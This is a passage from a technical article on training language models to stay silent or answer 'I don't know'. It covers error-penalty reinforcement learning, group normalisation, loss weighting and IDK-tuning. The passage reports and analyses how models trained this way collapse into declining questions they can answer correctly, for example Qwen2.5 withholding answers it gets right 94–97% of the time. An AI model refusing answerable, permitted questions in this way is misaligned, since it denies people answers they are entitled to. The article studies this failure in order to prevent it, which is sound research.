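Gemma may never have been trained on an empty response, which is the author's explanation for its low probability of outputting nothing, but that can't be the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues had removed all empty translations and still measured a probability of around one in 10,000. Guanaco also learned from full responses, and its probability was about 10,000 times higher than Gemma's. Something else in Gemma's training probably made its probability so low.

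Even at a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, the empty output is more probable than any single 33-token answer with a mean token probability of 0.5, or any 216-token answer with a mean of 0.9. The empty output could therefore be Gemma's most probable single output on open-ended prompts, although the author did not search for such cases.

In a further experiment, the author fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Gemma on requests for silence paired with empty responses, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The average probability of stopping immediately on the silence prompts was 86% after five examples and 99.7% after ten. In a test on 60 prompts, a version trained on nine examples output nothing for all 20 requests for silence and 18 of the 20 edge cases, but still responded to all 20 ordinary questions.

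This is weak evidence of restraint, because it comes from one author and one small model, with no repeated runs and no scores for the quality of the remaining answers. The distinction was also easy to learn, since a request to say nothing looks very different from "What's 2+2?". A model that can tell those two apart may still be unable to recognise the questions it would get wrong. The 18 silent edge cases don't show how far silence spread to prompts that needed an answer, because some of them also asked the model not to respond. The test does show that likelihood training can quickly turn an almost impossible output into the usual one.

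### What a silence reward has to work with

Reinforcement learning can reinforce silence only if the model samples it. Suppose a training run draws 500,000 responses and the probability of an empty output stays at its starting value. A model like LLaMA would produce about 56 empty outputs, and one like Guanaco would produce one or two. For Gemma 2, the chance of producing even one would be about 1 in 14,000. The same reward could therefore change one model and have no effect on another.

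How likely a model is to be silent before training depends as much on the form of silence as on the model. If a developer adds a special token for "I don't know", its starting probability rounds to zero, which is the same problem as with Gemma. If a chat model already writes "I don't know" occasionally, the reward can reinforce that answer from the beginning. When the scoring code accepts several forms of silence, training will start with whichever one the model already produces.

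If a model's starting probability of outputting nothing is near zero, a developer can raise it by first fine-tuning on examples of silence. The Gemma test suggests that this takes very few examples, which is also a reason for caution. If the examples contain only silence, the fine-tuning may make the model silent on far more prompts than the developer intended, even before any reward is applied. Mixing in ordinary prompts with full answers helps the model learn when to answer and when to stay silent.

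One run of the model on a prompt gives the probability of every possible first token, so the starting probability of an empty output can be measured without drawing thousands of samples. It is easy to read the wrong token's probability, though, because some models have more than one end token. Gemma has two, and the one its tokenizer reports by default is not the one that ends a reply. Generation software may also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which can reduce a small probability to exactly zero. *The Silence of the LLaMbs* at first mistook this for a deliberate block on empty replies. If a developer leaves such a filter on during reinforcement learning, even a model like LLaMA may never sample an empty output.

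## How reinforcement learning drives a model to answer nothing

Once a model has begun to sample silence, an error penalty can make it go silent first on prompts it would get wrong and then on prompts it would get right. Che and colleagues explain how this happens despite a KL anchor meant to keep the model near its starting point, and they reproduce it in two Qwen2.5 models. They treat the decision to answer separately from the content of the answer.

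### Two forces that fade together

For each prompt the model has a score v, which can be any number, and it answers with probability

σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

A score of 2 gives an 88% probability of answering, a score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −7 gives about 0.1%. Training changes the weights that produce v.

If the model's answer would be correct with probability q and the error penalty is λ, answering earns m = q − λ(1 − q) on average, which is positive only above the answer threshold. Silence earns nothing, so the expected reward for the prompt is σ(v) × m. Its slope with respect to v is

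push from the reward = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × m

The factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) is largest, at 0.25, when the model answers half the time. It shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain to answer or to stay silent. At an answer probability of 0.001, it is about 0.001, because the model produces an answer to learn from only once in 1,000 attempts.

The KL anchor, β × KL(new, base), pulls v back towards v₀, the score in the starting model:

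pull from the anchor = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × β(v₀ − v)

As v falls, the distance v₀ − v grows, which on its own would strengthen the pull. But each time the answer probability drops tenfold, the distance grows by only about 2.3, while the factor in front drops tenfold. The anchor's pull therefore weakens along with the reward's.

Earlier work had already shown that rewards lose their influence in this way. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that keeps a separate score for every option and follows the exact gradient. They proved that it eventually settles on the best option, and that after t updates its reward falls short of the best possible by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best option ever has. If answering is best but its probability falls as low as 0.001, the bound is a million divided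 by t. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway, and the bound guarantees nothing for the first million updates. In their example of a slow start, one option is worth 5 and two are worth 4. If the learner almost never picks the first option, it earns nearly a full point less than it could, yet its gradient is close to zero.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for language models in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The expected gradient for a prompt is near zero when the model's responses all earn nearly the same reward, even if that reward is poor. This applies to an almost silent model, which earns 0 nearly every time. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the update for a whole batch, so these prompts still contribute little relative to others. In experiments with GPT-2 and T5-base, higher learning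 rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied output were not enough to fix the problem either. Razin and colleagues thought nearly deterministic output was unlikely to cause trouble in language models except in extreme cases, but a collapse to silence is such a case.

Che and colleagues add that the anchor, a penalty on KL(new, base), weakens at the same rate as the training pressure it should oppose. So does a bonus for varied output. A penalty on the opposite divergence, KL(base, new), does not weaken this way, and neither does a penalty on how far the weights move.

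### How weak prompts silence strong ones

Suppose a model would get half of its prompts right 90% of the time and the other half right 20% of the time, and λ is 4.5. The answer threshold is 0.82. Answering a prompt from the first half gains 0.45 points on average (0.9 − 4.5 × 0.1), and answering one from the second half loses 3.4 (0.2 − 4.5 × 0.8). The best policy answers only the first half and earns an average of 0.225 points per prompt across both halves.

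Suppose that the starting model answers 88% of both kinds, and that a single bias sets v for all prompts. The reward pushes this bias according to the average of the two payoffs, (0.45 − 3.4)/2 = −1.475. The table shows the bias falling with β at 0.05, the top of the range Che and colleagues consider typical.

| Answer probability | σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor | Mean reward |
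|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.106 | −0.156 | 0 | −1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | −0.369 | 0.025 | −0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | −0.133 | 0.019 | −0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | −0.0146 | 0.0033 | −0.015 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | −0.0015 | 0.0004 | −0.0015 |

The anchor is weaker than the reward in every row. The two would balance only at a score of about −27.5, where the model would answer one prompt in a trillion.

A real model has more than one bias and can tell some prompts apart, but it still uses shared weights for them. Suppose an update on the weak prompts also moves v on the strong prompts, by a fraction k as much. While the model answers both kinds equally often, updates on the strong prompts raise v there in proportion to 0.45, and updates on the weak prompts lower it in proportion to 3.4k. If k is above 0.13, v on the strong prompts therefore falls. Even a modest overlap can cause this because the penalty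 is so much larger than the gain.

The same thing happens to game-playing agents. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe an agent that must walk down a corridor to a staircase and then descend. "Descend" is useless in the corridor, so training makes it less likely there. Because the agent represents the corridor and the staircase with overlapping features, "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase, before the agent has ever reached it. They prove that for a network whose last layer is linear, this probability falls exponentially with the accumulated updates. In trained networks, they measured correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 between the features of states where an action works and states where it doesn't. This suggests that overlaps well above 0.13 are common, although a correlation is not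 the same quantity as k. Their main remedy is to remove invalid actions from the agent's options in each state. A language-model developer can't do that with answering, because nobody knows in advance which answers will be wrong.

### What total silence costs

The anchor could still prevent collapse if total silence were expensive enough. For a model that starts by answering 88% of prompts, the divergence of total silence from the starting model is

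KL(silent, base) = ln(1 / 0.12) ≈ 2.12 nats

A nat is the unit of divergence based on natural logarithms. With β between 0.001 and 0.05, the anchor subtracts between 0.002 and 0.11 points for going silent, while silence raises the mean reward from −1.30 to 0. Total silence would score worse than the starting model only if β were above 0.61, more than ten times the usual maximum.

Starting from a base model that is less often silent does not raise the penalty for total silence much, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the base model's probability of silence. If the model initially answers 99.9% of prompts, the penalty for never answering is 6.9 nats.

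The calculation covers only the choice between answering and staying silent. The anchor also penalizes changes in what the model writes, in proportion to how often the model answers. If training has moved the answers away from those of the starting model, silence avoids part of that penalty, so the anchor itself slightly favors silence. This effect was negligible in the simulations by Che and colleagues.

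### The conditions for collapse

Collapse in this analysis needs three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it:

- **Answering everything loses points on average.** The mean chance of being correct must be below the answer threshold. In the example it is 0.55, against a threshold of 0.82. With λ at 1 the threshold would be 0.5 and the condition would fail.
- **Prompts share a bounded readout.** The model decides whether to answer from an internal confidence signal that stays between 0 and 1. It multiplies the signal by a learned weight and adds a bias that is common to all prompts.
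- **Silence is an action that the model samples in training.** A model that has to answer every training prompt and only reports its confidence has no silent state to fall into.

The second condition explains why the strong prompts don't recover. If every prompt had its own v, each would settle where its own reward and anchor balance, at v₀ + m/β. The shared factor would slow this process but not change the final scores. With β at 0.05, the strong prompts would end with a score of 11 and an answer probability of 99.998%, and the weak ones with a score of −66. This is the behaviour Chow's threshold prescribes. Separate parameters for each prompt are useless in practice, though, because they can't be applied to a prompt the model hasn't seen.

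Training keeps lowering a shared bias until the model answers strong prompts about 7.6 times as often as weak ones (3.4/0.45). At that point the gains offset the losses, the mean reward crosses zero and the bias begins to rise. To reach that ratio, the model has to put more weight on its confidence signal, but it learns to do so from sampled answers, which are now rare. Che and colleagues show that this weight grows only with the logarithm of training time. The model therefore leaves the silent state eventually, but the time this takes rises exponentially with the weight it needs.

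They simulated a version of the example in which the signal only partly separates the two kinds of prompt. Coverage is the share of prompts that the model is more likely to answer than not. After 10,000 units of training time, coverage was zero whether the signal was weak, medium or strong, although the best policies would have answered 3.5%, 25.9% and 46.9% of prompts, respectively. With a medium signal, the mean reward turned positive at about 11,500 units, and coverage returned between 30,000 and 50,000. With a weak signal, coverage was still zero after 10 million units. When they replaced the bounded signal with an unbounded one, the model escaped zero coverage by about 10,000 units and reached the best possible reward.

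In these simulations, a loss from answering everything does not by itself cause a lasting collapse. Answering everything becomes a loss at a penalty of 1.22 in this example, but the simulated model was answering some prompts within 10 units at every penalty up to 3.5. At a penalty of 4, coverage took between 7,400 and more than 10 million units to return, depending on the signal. A small increase in λ can therefore turn a brief dip into a collapse that lasts longer than any realistic training run.

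### Why the reward curve looks healthy

The mean reward rises during the collapse. In the example, it climbs from −1.30 towards 0 as coverage falls from 88% to zero. The model gains 4.5 points for each wrong answer it withholds and loses only 1 for each correct one.

The rate follows from the push. When the answer probability is small, the factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) is nearly equal to it, so v falls at a rate of 1.475 × σ(v). The inverse, 1/σ(v), then grows by 1.475 per unit of time, and after a while

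mean reward ≈ −1.475 × σ(v) ≈ −1/t

Raising the mean reward from −0.1 to −0.01 takes about ten times as long as it took to reach −0.1. Che and colleagues prove that their fuller model, which includes a learned confidence signal, follows almost the same law until shortly before the escape. The anchor strength, β, has little effect. In simulations, reducing it from 0.001 to 0.0001 changed the time at which the reward crossed zero by 3.2%.

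On a training dashboard, the reward rises steeply and then slowly levels off, as it usually does when training succeeds. The level at which the curve flattens is more informative than its shape. A model that never answers gets a reward of zero, whereas one that had learned to answer only the strong prompts would get 0.225. A plot of coverage would show the problem immediately.

### What group normalisation changes

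The analysis so far uses the plain reward, but group-normalised training also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes three common methods as different treatments of this standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO changes which groups contribute.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group speeds up the collapse while most groups still contain several answers. As answers become rarer, rewards within a group vary less, so the division enlarges the remaining differences. The push toward silence then shrinks with the square root of the answer probability instead of the probability itself, and the mean reward approaches zero like 1/t² rather than 1/t.

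Later, most groups contain no answer, or just one. An all-silent group gives no reward gradient, and with an answer probability of 0.001 and groups of eight, 99.2% of groups are all silent. In a group of G responses with one answer, let the answer's reward be r. The group mean is r/G and the standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, so the answer's normalised score is

(r − r/G) / (|r|√(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1)

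Normalisation cancels out the size of the reward. In a group of eight, a lone correct answer scores 2.65 and a lone wrong answer scores −2.65, whether the developer sets λ to 1 or to 9. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in the extreme case, a group of two responses, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

Gains and losses now count equally, as they do when λ is 1, so the answer threshold has moved to 0.5. If λ is 4.5 and the model is right on a prompt 60% of the time, answering loses 1.2 points on average under the developer's rule, but the normalised update makes answering more likely. This continues until groups contain more than the occasional answer and the penalty regains some of its effect. When the model's accuracy on a prompt is between 0.5 and the developer's intended threshold, the answer probability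 can settle at a level that depends more on group size than on λ.

In the worked example, this would stop the collapse before total silence. When the model answers everything, it is right 55% of the time, which is below the intended threshold of 0.82 but above 0.5. If all prompts share one bias and each group has eight responses, the upward and downward pushes on the answer probability balance at about 0.2. The model would still answer weak prompts as often as strong ones. If fewer than half of its answers were right, the answer probability would keep falling.

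Normalisation can also start a model's shift towards silence. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on short factual questions and sorted the groups of sampled responses by their contents. Among the groups that affect whether a model learns to be silent, most contained only wrong answers and silence. In such a group, normalisation gives silence a positive score whenever its reward is higher than that of a wrong answer, however small the difference. One silent response among seven wrong ones scores 2.65. Early in training, this happens even on questions the model could answer after more practice, because the group does not yet contain a correct answer that would score higher than silence.

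DAPO discards all-silent groups, which contribute nothing, and draws new ones until the batch is full. Che and colleagues prove that this can't prevent the collapse. The discarded groups had no effect on the average update, so the surviving groups push the model in the same direction as before. The filter only makes each update larger and increases the number of responses it needs. At an answer probability of 0.001 with groups of eight, the trainer has to sample about 125 groups to keep one.

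The collapse proceeds at the same rate per sampled response with or without the filter, but faster per update with it. A KL anchor acts once per update, so the filter also makes it about 125 times weaker for the same number of responses, although DAPO as published has no KL anchor. In practice, developers cap the number of attempts to fill a batch, and training then stalls.

### The Qwen2.5 experiments

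Che and colleagues first tested the mathematics by freezing Qwen2.5 1.5B and training only an added four-parameter gate that decided whether to answer. They took the rewards from answers they had graded beforehand. The push varied with the answer probability to the power 0.507 with normalisation (0.5 predicted) and 0.951 without it (1 predicted). λ made no difference to the normalised push when answers were sparse, as predicted. They could not test the effect of discarding all-silent groups, because such groups used up the sampling budget from the first step, so that result rests on the proof and on exact calculation.

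The main experiment trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 1.5B on trivia questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and PopQA. For 80% of the questions, the model answered correctly between 15% and 35% of the time. For the other 20%, it answered correctly at least 90% of the time. The penalty for a wrong answer was 4.5, so answering every question would earn a strongly negative reward on average, even though a fifth of the questions were clearly worth answering.

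The first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, and a refusal ended the response. The researchers could therefore read the exact probability of answering from the model instead of estimating it from samples. They compared each response's reward with the average of the others in its group and did not divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation could not have caused a collapse. A badly implemented KL anchor is also an unlikely cause, because they applied the anchor through the reward, which *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) identifies as the principled way to penalise KL(new, base).

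On 500 high-accuracy questions kept out of training, the median answer probability fell from 1.000 to below 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000, it was at most 0.00002.

The model stopped answering questions it could still answer correctly, even though its reward favoured answering them. To check whether training had damaged the model's knowledge, the researchers forced it to answer each of the 500 questions 256 times at several points in training. On average, 94% to 97% of the answers were correct throughout. In the three runs, 461, 433 and 432 of the questions also passed a stricter check, which required the statistical lower bound on accuracy to stay above the 0.82 threshold at every test.

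As a control, the researchers repeated each run with the same random numbers but removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions, while keeping the anchor on them. The median answer probability on the 500 questions then stayed at 1.000 at every measurement, so the penalties on the low-accuracy questions had made the model stop answering the strong ones. On a fixed batch at the end of training, the reward gradient in the collapsed runs was 0, and the gradient from the anchor on the answer choice was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control runs, the reward gradient had a size of 108.

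The 7-billion-parameter model began differently, because it was already cautious. Given the option to refuse, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, against 91% without the option. The penalty therefore had less overconfidence to correct, but the model's answer probability on the strong questions still collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. In the control, the median answer probability rose from 0.555 to 0.93 in the same ten steps and then to 1.000.

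Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the larger model escaped the silent state. Its median answer probability returned to 1.0 and its reward gradient recovered. But the mean was only 0.65, so the model had resumed answering more than half of the strong questions while still giving no answer to many others. The theory predicts a late escape of this kind but not its timing, and the smaller model showed no sign of one in 8,000 steps. With only one 7B run, it is too early to attribute the escape to model size.

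Errors in the automatic grading do not explain the results. A manual check of 3,600 graded answers found that the grader often rejected correct answers given in another form, such as an alias. True accuracy on the weak questions was about 30% to 35%, not the measured 23%. With this correction, average accuracy over the whole mixture was about 46%, still far below the threshold.

### How far the result reaches

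The experiments are strong evidence that the mechanism exists, mainly because the collapse disappears when the control removes one force. They are much weaker evidence of how often it occurs. Both models belong to one family, and the researchers built the training mixture to meet the conditions for collapse. The model's first token, one of two prescribed symbols, determined whether it answered. Che and colleagues did not test free-form refusals, in which a model may reason for several sentences before declining. Their theorems also do not cover ordinary transformers, because these use the same weights to decide whether to answer and what to write. The experiments show that collapse can occur in such transformers, but the proven rates may not apply to them.

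Gao and colleagues fill part of this gap. Their models, one of which was a Llama, declined in words such as "I don't know". The rewards were 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so λ was only 1, but the questions were hard enough that answering all of them would still lose points. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama got 40.0% of the test questions right and Qwen 30.1%. Gao and colleagues report that the rate of declining rose quickly early in training while accuracy fell, and that models often ended up declining every question, which they call the *abstention trap*.

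The final models in Gao and colleagues' main comparison did not go completely silent. Llama stayed silent on 53.6% of the test questions and got 34.9% right. Qwen stayed silent on 83.0% and got 11.9% right, about half the 23.0% it got right with prompting alone. Both models could have answered more questions correctly, since Llama reached 56.3% and Qwen 37.0% when trained without a penalty for errors. Gao and colleagues attribute the trap to groups without a correct answer, but training on questions a model answers poorly could also make it silent on questions it answers well. Either cause would produce the same excess silence, and no control separates them. They also describe the trap as irreversible, but the 7B model escaped it, although 6,000 silent steps would exhaust many training budgets.

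The first condition for collapse into silence is that answering everything loses points, which is common on hard questions. Che and colleagues point to AA-Omniscience, a 2025 leaderboard that scores models with an error penalty of 1. Only three of more than 36 models scored above zero when it launched. They argue that training the others with the same rule would at first push them towards silence. Their argument assumes that models refuse exactly when their confidence is below a fixed level, and they concede that part of the derivation is not rigorous. The leaderboard's questions are also deliberately difficult, and a developer can choose an easier training mixture. If the mixture includes enough prompts that the model gets right, answering everything earns points and the first condition no longer holds.

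## Combining silence with a likelihood loss

As a model collapses to silence, the reward and the KL anchor both weaken because each acts in proportion to how often the model answers. Likelihood training uses supplied text, so it can change the probability of a response the model almost never produces. A developer can use it to teach silence by making an empty output or a silent token the target on some prompts. A developer can also use the same loss with full answers as targets, alongside a silence reward, to stop the model from going silent altogether.

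### How averaging weighs a silent example

Suppose a batch contains a 200-token answer and an empty output, whose only target is the end-of-sequence token. *Token averaging* divides the total loss by the number of target tokens, 201, so the empty example gets 1/201 of the weight, or about 0.5%. *Sequence averaging* takes the mean loss of each example and then averages those means, so the empty example gets half the weight.

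An empty example with a small weight can still contribute a sizeable share of the loss at the start of training. A model that assigns an empty output a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, as Gemma 2 does, has a loss of 22.7 on the empty example. If it assigns each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.5, its loss on the answer is 138.6. Under token averaging, the empty example then makes up 14% of the total loss until the model learns it.

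The first token determines whether the model answers or stays silent, and the other 199 tokens of the answer train what it writes after that. Token averaging gives the two examples equal weight at the first position, 1/201 each, even though silence accounts for just one of the 201 tokens. Sequence averaging gives the end-of-sequence token a weight of 1/2 and the first token of the answer only 1/400, so silence outweighs answering by 200 to 1 at that position.

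The ratio matters most when a model can't tell which prompts call for silence. Likelihood training then moves the probability of silence towards silence's share of the weight at the first position:

p(silence) = weight of silent first tokens / weight of all first tokens

With one silent example and one answer, token averaging leads to a 50% probability of silence and sequence averaging to 200/201, or 99.5%. A model that could tell the two kinds of prompt apart perfectly would learn the right response to each under either average. For a model that partly confuses them, sequence averaging over long answers and empty outputs creates a strong bias towards silence, even if the developer has balanced the number of examples of each kind.

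### When most targets are silent

Patel and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on synthetic group discussions in which the assistant speaks exactly once. On all the other turns, the target is a single silent token. The loss is averaged over the silent tokens and the assistant's text, and excludes the people's messages. In a discussion with seven quiet turns and a 50-token contribution, the silent tokens would have 7/57 of the weight, or 12%. But the first token of the contribution would have only 1/57, so silence would outweigh speech by seven to one among the tokens that determine whether the model speaks.

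On held-out discussions, the trained model emitted the silent token on 96.6% of the turns that called for it, compared with 81.7% for the same model with only a prompt. This measure leaves out the turns that called for speech, so a model that never spoke would score 100%. Patel and colleagues also report perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the assistant's reference text. Total silence would raise perplexity only a little, because only the first of many tokens would become improbable. Neither figure measures how often the model spoke when it should have, which is a serious gap because Nama and colleagues used the same kind of silent token and found that their smaller models never spoke.

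A second version of the system uses RoBERTa, a much smaller classifier, to decide whether to speak, and runs Llama only when the classifier chooses speech. Llama is then trained only on contributions, so silence is never a training target. The classifier was right on 93.2% of the silent turns and took about a fifth of the time per turn. The classifier can still learn to choose silence every time, but this would not harm Llama, and a developer could retrain the classifier separately.

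The imbalance is larger in the live-video data of Li and colleagues, where silence is right more than 94% of the time. Their model has 9 billion parameters, slightly more than the small models discussed here. It starts every turn with one of two control tokens, one for silence and one for a response, and its loss treats these separately from ordinary text:

loss = ¼ × (mean focal loss on silent tokens + mean focal loss on response tokens) + mean loss on all other tokens

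Because the loss is averaged separately for each kind of control token, the rare decisions to respond count as much in total as the common decisions to stay silent. In the first stage, where 96.3% of the decisions are silent, a single response token counts 26 times as much as a single silent one. The *focal loss* also multiplies each control token's loss by (1 − p)², where p is the model's probability for the correct token. This leaves 1% of the loss when p is 0.9 and 25% when p is 0.5, so long stretches of video in which silence is obviously right have little effect on training.

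Suppose the model could not tell one moment from another. Ordinary likelihood training would give silence a probability of 96.3% at every moment, so the model would never speak if software always picked the more probable token. With the balanced loss, the probability would be 50%. But a model trained with the balanced loss that makes the best use of what it sees would favour speaking whenever the true chance that speech is called for exceeds 3.7%, so most of its borderline remarks would be unwanted. Li and colleagues partly counter this in the last stage of training with examples in which silence is the right response to an irrelevant or repeated event.

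Their model scored 12.8% on tasks in StreamArena, a video test, that require a model to stay silent until a specified event occurs and then speak. Its predecessor scored 3.7%, and people score 91.5%. The new model also had more varied training data and a longer memory, so the balanced loss may account for only part of the gain. When Patel and colleagues tried focal loss on their RoBERTa classifier, it did not improve the results.

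A developer can balance the data instead of the loss. *Teaching a Tiny Model When to Shut-Up* describes an informal project, completed in less than two days, in which jeremysoojk fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose among four actions in a typed chat: wait, respond, interject, or continue a reply already in progress. The final set of 702 synthetic examples is split almost evenly among the four, so always waiting would be right only about a quarter of the time. An early version trained on 500 examples chose the right action in 92.5% of cases on a separate 40-case test, which is too small to reveal much about rare mistakes. Balancing the data has the same drawback as balancing the loss, because the right proportions in most real chats are far from even.

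### Matching a human speaking rate

A trainer can also set a target for how much the model speaks overall. In *Proact-VL*, Yan, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter video model to comment on computer games. A small added network takes the model's internal state as input once a second and outputs a probability of speaking. The model speaks if that probability exceeds a fixed threshold. The network's main loss is a likelihood loss that compares the probability with whether a human commentator was speaking at that second. Seconds in which the commentator starts or stops count five times as much as the rest.

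To this loss they add a smoothness term, which penalises jumps in the probability while the commentator neither starts nor stops, and a rate term:

rate penalty = (average speaking probability − human speaking rate)²

If commentators speak 60% of the time, a model that never speaks gets a penalty of 0.36. On video where speech is right only 5% of the time, the penalty would be 0.0025, which is too small to matter much. The rate term also doesn't measure timing, so in the first case a model that spoke at random for 60% of the seconds would get no penalty.

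The rate term also cannot restore speech in a model that has already gone silent. Its pull on the score that determines the speaking probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as the model goes silent. The pull of a KL(new, base) anchor shrinks too. When p is 0.001 and the human rate is 60%, the rate term's pull is about 0.0012, while the ordinary likelihood loss pulls with a strength of 1 − p, or 0.999, at each second when the commentator spoke. In this design, the likelihood loss therefore protects against total silence, and the rate term adjusts the amount of speech in a model that is still speaking.

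Yan and colleagues tested the smoothness and rate terms by training a model without them. F1, which combines the share of the model's speech that was well timed with the share of wanted speech that it delivered, was 11.0% without the terms and 60.1% with them. Yan and colleagues removed both terms together, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributes. The model trained without them still spoke, but only 12% of its speech was well timed. With both terms but no likelihood loss on the speaking decision, F1 was 47.4%.

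The fixed threshold can silence the model as well. When Yan and colleagues set it to 1.0, the model produced no commentary during a five-minute game clip, but its speaking probability still rose slightly when the human commentator spoke. The probability therefore still distinguished better moments to speak from worse ones, and lowering the threshold would have let the model speak again without further training.

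### IDK-tuning

An older method trains a model to express doubt about every token it predicts. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a special [IDK] token to the vocabularies of several models and continued training them on ordinary text, with no labelled questions. They call the method *IDK-tuning*. If the model's most probable next token is the correct one, the target stays as it was. If not, the trainer moves a fraction u of the target probability from the correct token to [IDK]:

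u = C × (1 − p(correct token) / p(most probable token))

C is a cap between 0 and 1, which Cohen and colleagues set to ½. Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of" and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 and "France" 0.2. Then u is ½ × (1 − 0.2/0.5), or 0.3, and the new target is 70% "France" and 30% [IDK]. Training on this target teaches the model to express uncertainty while it also learns the right answer.

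Cohen and colleagues call u the uncertainty factor, but it measures how far the correct token's probability falls below that of the model's top choice. If a model gave "Germany" 0.9 and the correct answer, "France", 0.01, u would be almost at its maximum, even though the model would not be uncertain in the usual sense. This is reasonable for a method meant to replace wrong answers with [IDK], but it means that the training signal comes from errors and not directly from the model's uncertainty.

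#### The collapse to [IDK]

When Cohen and colleagues used the new loss without safeguards, the model always ended up putting most of its probability on [IDK]. They don't derive this collapse, but a feedback loop in the formula would produce it, because the most probable token can be [IDK] itself.

Suppose ten next words are equally likely at some point in a text, and the model gives [IDK] 20% and each word 8%. Whichever word comes next, its probability is 40% of [IDK]'s, so with no cap (C = 1) the formula moves 60% of the target to [IDK]. Once training has raised [IDK] to 60% and lowered each word to 4%, the formula moves 93%. [IDK] receives more of the target as it becomes more probable, and this loop ends only when its probability reaches 100%. Most positions in ordinary text have several plausible next words, so the loop could start almost anywhere.

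With the cap at ½, [IDK] can never receive more than half of the target. In the ten-word example, it would settle at about 44% and still be the most probable token, because the ten words share the remainder. This may be why [IDK] appeared so often in longer texts that Cohen and colleagues ignored it when they tested their model on summaries. Where only one next word is right, that word keeps at least half of the target, so [IDK] can't overtake it.

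The other safeguard is a penalty of −log(1 − p([IDK])), which the trainer adds only when the model's most probable token is correct. This discourages the model from assigning probability to [IDK] when its top prediction is right. The penalty is 0.01 when the [IDK] probability is 1% and 0.51 when it is 40%. It can help prevent a collapse but can't reverse one, because a model that always predicts [IDK] is never correct and so never incurs the penalty.

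With both safeguards, most training runs were stable. In tests on Mistral 7B, the penalty made the model output [IDK] less often where the original model had been right, and had little effect on how often it did so where the original had been wrong. Making u depend on the size of the error, rather than fixing it, had the same benefit. Raising the cap increased both wanted and unwanted uses of [IDK], but it increased the wanted ones more.

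#### What the model learned to withhold

Cohen and colleagues report precision, the share of attempted answers that were right, and recall, the share of all questions the model got right. We can use these figures to calculate how many answers were wrong and how many times the model stayed silent.

| Mistral 7B, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | [IDK] |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, original model | 52 | 48 | 0 |
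| TriviaQA, after IDK-tuning | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| PopQA, original model | 36 | 65 | 0 |
| PopQA, after IDK-tuning | 21 | 6 | 74 |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to 101.)

On TriviaQA, the model withheld more than half of its wrong answers without giving fewer right ones. On PopQA, which asks about less familiar subjects, it avoided nine-tenths of its errors but also lost two-fifths of its right answers. Further training on the same text with the ordinary loss left the original figures almost unchanged, so the extra text did not cause the improvement.

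Semantic entropy, which needs no training, came close to IDK-tuning. The version that Cohen and colleagues tested samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and stays silent unless one group has a majority. On TriviaQA, it got 52.5% of the questions right, and 68.5% of its answers were correct, compared with 72.5% after IDK-tuning. The gap was wider on PopQA, where the two methods got almost the same number of questions right, but 68.7% of semantic entropy's answers were correct, compared with 78.1% after IDK-tuning. IDK-tuning doesn't require sampling several answers to each question, but it took a billion tokens of further training.

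#### The small Pythia models

IDK-tuning failed on the two smallest Pythia models, which have 70 million and 160 million parameters. Their accuracy fell sharply. Their predictions spread towards a uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, rather than collapsing to [IDK]. At the worst point, none of the 160-million-parameter model's predictions were correct. Both models recovered somewhat towards the end of training but remained well below their original quality.

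Cohen and colleagues traced the failure to the start of training. A newly added token starts with a tiny probability, which the computer rounded to zero in these two models. This made both the loss on targets that include [IDK] and the first updates very large. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the starting probability was below 5 × 10⁻⁹ but not zero, and training was stable. They suggest giving [IDK] a better starting point, or a small bias in its favour, but did not test this.

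The safeguards against [IDK] could not have helped, because they limit the probability of [IDK], which was already very low. A developer who watched only the number of correct answers would have seen the same fall in both kinds of collapse. The spread of the predicted probabilities distinguishes them, because a model that has collapsed to [IDK] puts most of its probability on one token, whereas these two models had lost much of their ability to predict text.

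### Adding answered examples to a silence reward

The methods so far use likelihood training alone. A developer who trains with an error penalty could add a likelihood loss on prompts with full answers, so that every update also trains the model to answer. Che and colleagues do not analyse this mixture. The calculation below extends their model of the decision to answer to cover it, and is not an experimental result.

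Let all prompts share one score v, let a = σ(v) be the probability of answering, and let m be the average loss from answering. As before, the reward pushes v down with strength a(1 − a)m.

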